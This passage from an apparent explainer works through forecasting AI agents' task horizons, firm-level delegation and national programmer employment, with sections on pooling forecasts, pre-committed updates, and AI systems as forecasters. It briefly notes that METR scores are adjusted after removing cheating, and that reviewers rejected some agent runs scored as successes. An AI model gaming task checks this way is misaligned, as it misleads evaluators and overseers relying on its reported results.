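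| An effect that depends on adoption, such as a firm's need for staff | Multiply conditional probabilities | Compare with trials and records from firms that already use agents | Inferring the effect directly from test scores |
| A collective or political response, such as a law restricting agents | Write scenarios, then make forecasts conditional on them | Run experiments on groups, or see whether a plan survives every scenario | Assuming that everyone will go on behaving as they do now |

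Forecasts of capability are more trustworthy than forecasts of deployment. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a robust signal and forecasts of economic impact as a weak one, based on how consistent and independent the evidence is. Most of the methods they review are designed to forecast capability, and few address deployment directly. Estimates of deployment also change more from one survey to the next. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier, while the date for the full automation of labour became 48 years earlier. The implied delay between the two shrank from 104 years to 69, which suggests that respondents had no firm view of how long deployment takes.

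### One forecast at three scales

Take a firm with 200 programmers who spend half their time on maintenance, such as fixing faults and updating old code. Its managers want to know three things:

- whether agents will handle week-long software tasks at 80% success by the end of 2027;
- whether the firm will have handed at least half of its maintenance work to agents by the end of 2028, measured by the hours that work took in 2026;
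- whether national employment of programmers will be at least 10% lower in 2029 than in 2026.

The inputs below are illustrative unless the text names a source.

#### The agents

By November 2026, the best agents had a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person a working week. If the ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons were 5.5, as it was for GPT-5, their 80% horizon would be about 7.3 hours. METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends, so the same doubling times can be used for both.

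The managers also need a rule for settling the question. METR does not measure every leading model, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave no 80% figure. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes. The rule could therefore be the highest 80% horizon that METR publishes by the end of January 2028 for a model released in 2027 or earlier, after it has removed cheating. If METR publishes only a 50% horizon, the managers could divide it by 5.5.

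Next the managers have to choose a growth rate. The recent doubling time is 110 days and the one since 2019 is 196 days. AI is speeding up research, which favours the faster rate, but developers may soon run out of cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning, which favours the slower one. Suppose the managers give the fast trend a weight of 60% and the slow one 40%. They also assume a two-in-three chance that the result will be within a factor of two of the value projected from whichever trend holds.

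| | Fast trend | Slow trend | 60:40 mixture | Averaged doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 110 days | 196 days | – | 144 days |
| Median horizon, end of 2027 | 94 hours | 31 hours | 62 hours | 51 hours |
| Chance of at least 40 hours | 89% | 35% | 67% | 64% |
| Chance of at least 160 hours | 22% | 1% | 14% | 5% |

The 67% is a weighted average of the two probabilities, 0.6 × 89% + 0.4 × 35%. Averaging the doubling times instead gives nearly the same answer for a week-long task, but makes a month-long task look just over a third as likely. The averaged doubling time assumes medium growth, which neither trend predicts, and leaves out much of the chance that growth stays fast.

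Suppose the managers add a third trend to represent a further acceleration, with a doubling time of 55 days, and give it a 10% weight by taking five percentage points from each of the other two. The chance of a 40-hour horizon rises only from 67% to 71%, while the chance of a 160-hour horizon rises from 14% to 22%. An unlikely acceleration therefore matters more to a firm preparing for month-long projects than to one planning around week-long tasks.

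#### The firm

Success on METR's tasks would not determine which work the firm delegates to agents. Naam found that horizons in tests were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI. If the same ratio applied to the firm, a 40-hour horizon in tests would be about 73 minutes on its own work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains.

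On the other hand, many maintenance jobs take less than an hour, so the firm might delegate a lot of them even if agents fall short of 40 hours. The managers estimate a 50% chance that the firm will delegate at least half of its maintenance jobs if agents reach 40 hours, and a 20% chance if they don't. The overall chance is 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.2, or 40%.

#### The country

One firm's decision has almost no effect on national employment, but it is evidence about what similar employers are doing. Suppose the chance of a 10% fall in programmers' employment is 40% if this firm has delegated half of its maintenance and 20% if it hasn't, whatever the horizon turns out to be.

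Multiplying along the chain gives 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 13%, which is the probability that all three events happen. But employment could also fall after agents miss the 40-hour mark and the firm delegates anyway (0.33 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 3%), or without much delegation at this firm (0.6 × 0.2, or 12%). Adding the three gives a 28% chance that employment falls. A manager who used the 13% figure instead would underestimate the risk to programmers' jobs by more than half.

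#### How the interval widens

To get a range for employment, the managers need amounts as well as probabilities. Suppose that delegated work still takes a fifth of its original hours, because people have to write instructions and review the results. As maintenance is half of all programming time, handing over a share d of it saves 0.5 × 0.8 × d, or 0.4d, of the firm's programming hours. If other employers delegate f times as much as this firm, and demand for software grows by a factor D, then

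employment in 2029 / employment in 2026 = D × (1 − 0.4 × d × f).

With medians of 45% for d, 0.6 for f and 1.10 for D, employment falls by 2%. The first row of the next table includes only uncertainty about the horizon, which puts d between 30% and 60%. Each later row adds one more source of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty added | Range of the input | 80% interval for the change in employment |
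|---|---|---|
| Agents' horizon at the end of 2027 | 19 to 185 hours | −6% to +2% |
| How much the firm delegates at a given horizon | d from 15% to 75% in all | −10% to +6% |
| How far other employers follow | f from 0.3 to 0.9 | −13% to +7% |
| Demand for software | D from 0.95 to 1.30 | −19% to +18% |

The last two rows assume the uncertainties are independent and add their squares on a logarithmic scale, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once. The final interval implies a 28% chance of a fall of at least 10%, the same as the calculation by branches. If the two results had differed, the managers would have known that some of their inputs were inconsistent.

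With these inputs, even perfect knowledge of the 2027 horizon would narrow the final interval by only about one percentage point. Demand for software adds far more uncertainty than anything else, so anyone forecasting national employment would do better to spend less time refining the trend in horizons and more time studying what customers buy when software gets cheaper. The final interval may be somewhat too wide, because more delegation would probably make software cheaper and so raise demand, partly offsetting delegation's direct effect on employment.

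### Pooling several people's forecasts

The managers could also ask other people. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of the 10% fall in employment at 5%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 80%. The median is 25% and the mean is 33%. Averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 28%.

These methods respond differently to extreme answers. If the most pessimistic forecaster says 99% instead of 80%, the median stays at 25% and the mean rises to 37%, but the log-odds average rises to 42%, because going from 80% to 99% is a bigger step on the log-odds scale than going from 15% to 70%. Giving an extreme answer this much influence is reasonable if the forecaster has strong evidence, but dangerous if they are careless. Anyone who plans to average log-odds should therefore limit answers beforehand to a range such as 2% to 98%, or use the median instead.

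A pooled forecast should sometimes be more extreme than any individual forecast. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each sees an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Someone who knew all three pieces of evidence would put the odds at 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is 89%. If all three people had seen the same evidence, 67% would be correct. Forecasters of AI agents are closer to sharing the same evidence, because so many of them rely on METR's measurements. Their agreement is therefore a poor reason to make the pooled forecast more extreme.

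Choosing whom to include can matter more than the formula used to combine their forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of AI forecasting systems, or bots, with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them, so the weaker bots' errors did not cancel out.

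### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Forecasters who decide what news means only after it arrives can explain away almost anything. They can avoid this by writing down beforehand which observations would change the forecast, and by how much. In the worked example, the managers could commit to a review on 1 June 2027, when the 80% horizon would be about 24 hours on the fast trend and about 14 hours on the slow one.

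The managers can update the weights with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on the fast trend by how many times as likely the observation is on that trend as on the slow one. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A measurement of 30 hours is about 1.7 times as likely on the fast trend, so the odds rise to 2.5 and the fast trend's weight rises to 72%. The managers then extend both trends from the new measurement.

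| 80% horizon on 1 June 2027 | New weight on the fast trend | New chance of 40 hours by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 48% | 41% |
| 20 hours | 62% | 71% |
| 30 hours | 72% | 88% |

The weights change little, because after six months the two trends are still less than one doubling apart and measurements are noisy. A manager who abandoned the slow trend after a single good result would therefore be overreacting. Most of the change in the forecast comes from the new starting point.

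Large revisions can still be justified. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Until then, even the most bullish of them had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If a group publishes in advance how far it would move its dates in response to such an assessment, readers can judge whether it has overreacted.

The observation has to be unambiguous too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. As AI proved theorems over the following months, she decided that the prediction had failed, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she concedes that this was less clear than she had assumed. A rule stating who must have written the paper, and whether submission or acceptance counts, would have prevented the ambiguity.

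Each forecast in the chain needs to be checked against its own data. The firm could lower its forecast of delegation if reviewers send back more than half of the agents' changes for two quarters in a row. For national employment, it could track software sales alongside hiring. If hiring fell while sales rose, that would suggest that agents are replacing programmers faster than demand for software is growing.

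Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing what to observe according to the decision being made. Security measures should depend on what agents can do, because a dangerous capability matters before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for measurable effects on jobs before helping workers, provided they have already built the retraining programmes and set aside the money. The review advises against responding automatically when AI passes a threshold, because it has passed many that once seemed remarkable, and people disputed their significance each time. A firm deciding how many people to recruit has less reason to avoid automatic responses, since its managers can agree on the numbers beforehand and reverse most hiring decisions later.

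### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do much of this work themselves. In the summer 2026 comparison on Metaculus, the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 result was a statistical tie, since a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 93% of the time if the two teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

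A tie does not prove that the teams are equal. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reported that the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The spring questions concerned events between January and May 2026, so they tested forecasts over a few months at most.

The other main comparison, ForecastBench, tests AI systems against superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model examine their reasoning. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions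 in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Some of the AI systems' apparent skill may come from copying market prices. About half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the systems can see the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on these questions could therefore mean that both stay near the market price, which would not help a firm whose question has no market. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, adds that some of the market questions can be answered from sports or climate records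 and are unlike the unfamiliar problems its clients bring.

The worked example depends on conditional forecasts, and the evidence that AI can make these well is weaker. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

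Causal questions are harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a firm had not adopted agents. The institute is trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to find the true effect, then compare it with an AI system's forecast. This does not test whether a system that forecasts effects well in the game can also do so for labour markets.

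AI systems' long-range forecasts have barely been tested, because the systems are too new for questions about 2029 to have answers. They also seem to share people's tendency to underestimate AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Combining people's forecasts with those of AI systems will not correct an error that both share.

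AI systems are already useful for the laborious parts of a forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the forecasting company Preseen, says that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. The managers in the example could have an AI system re-estimate every branch for ten levels of demand and five levels of review, which would cost too much with a panel of people. They should first test it on conditional questions from the firm's own past, with the answers hidden.
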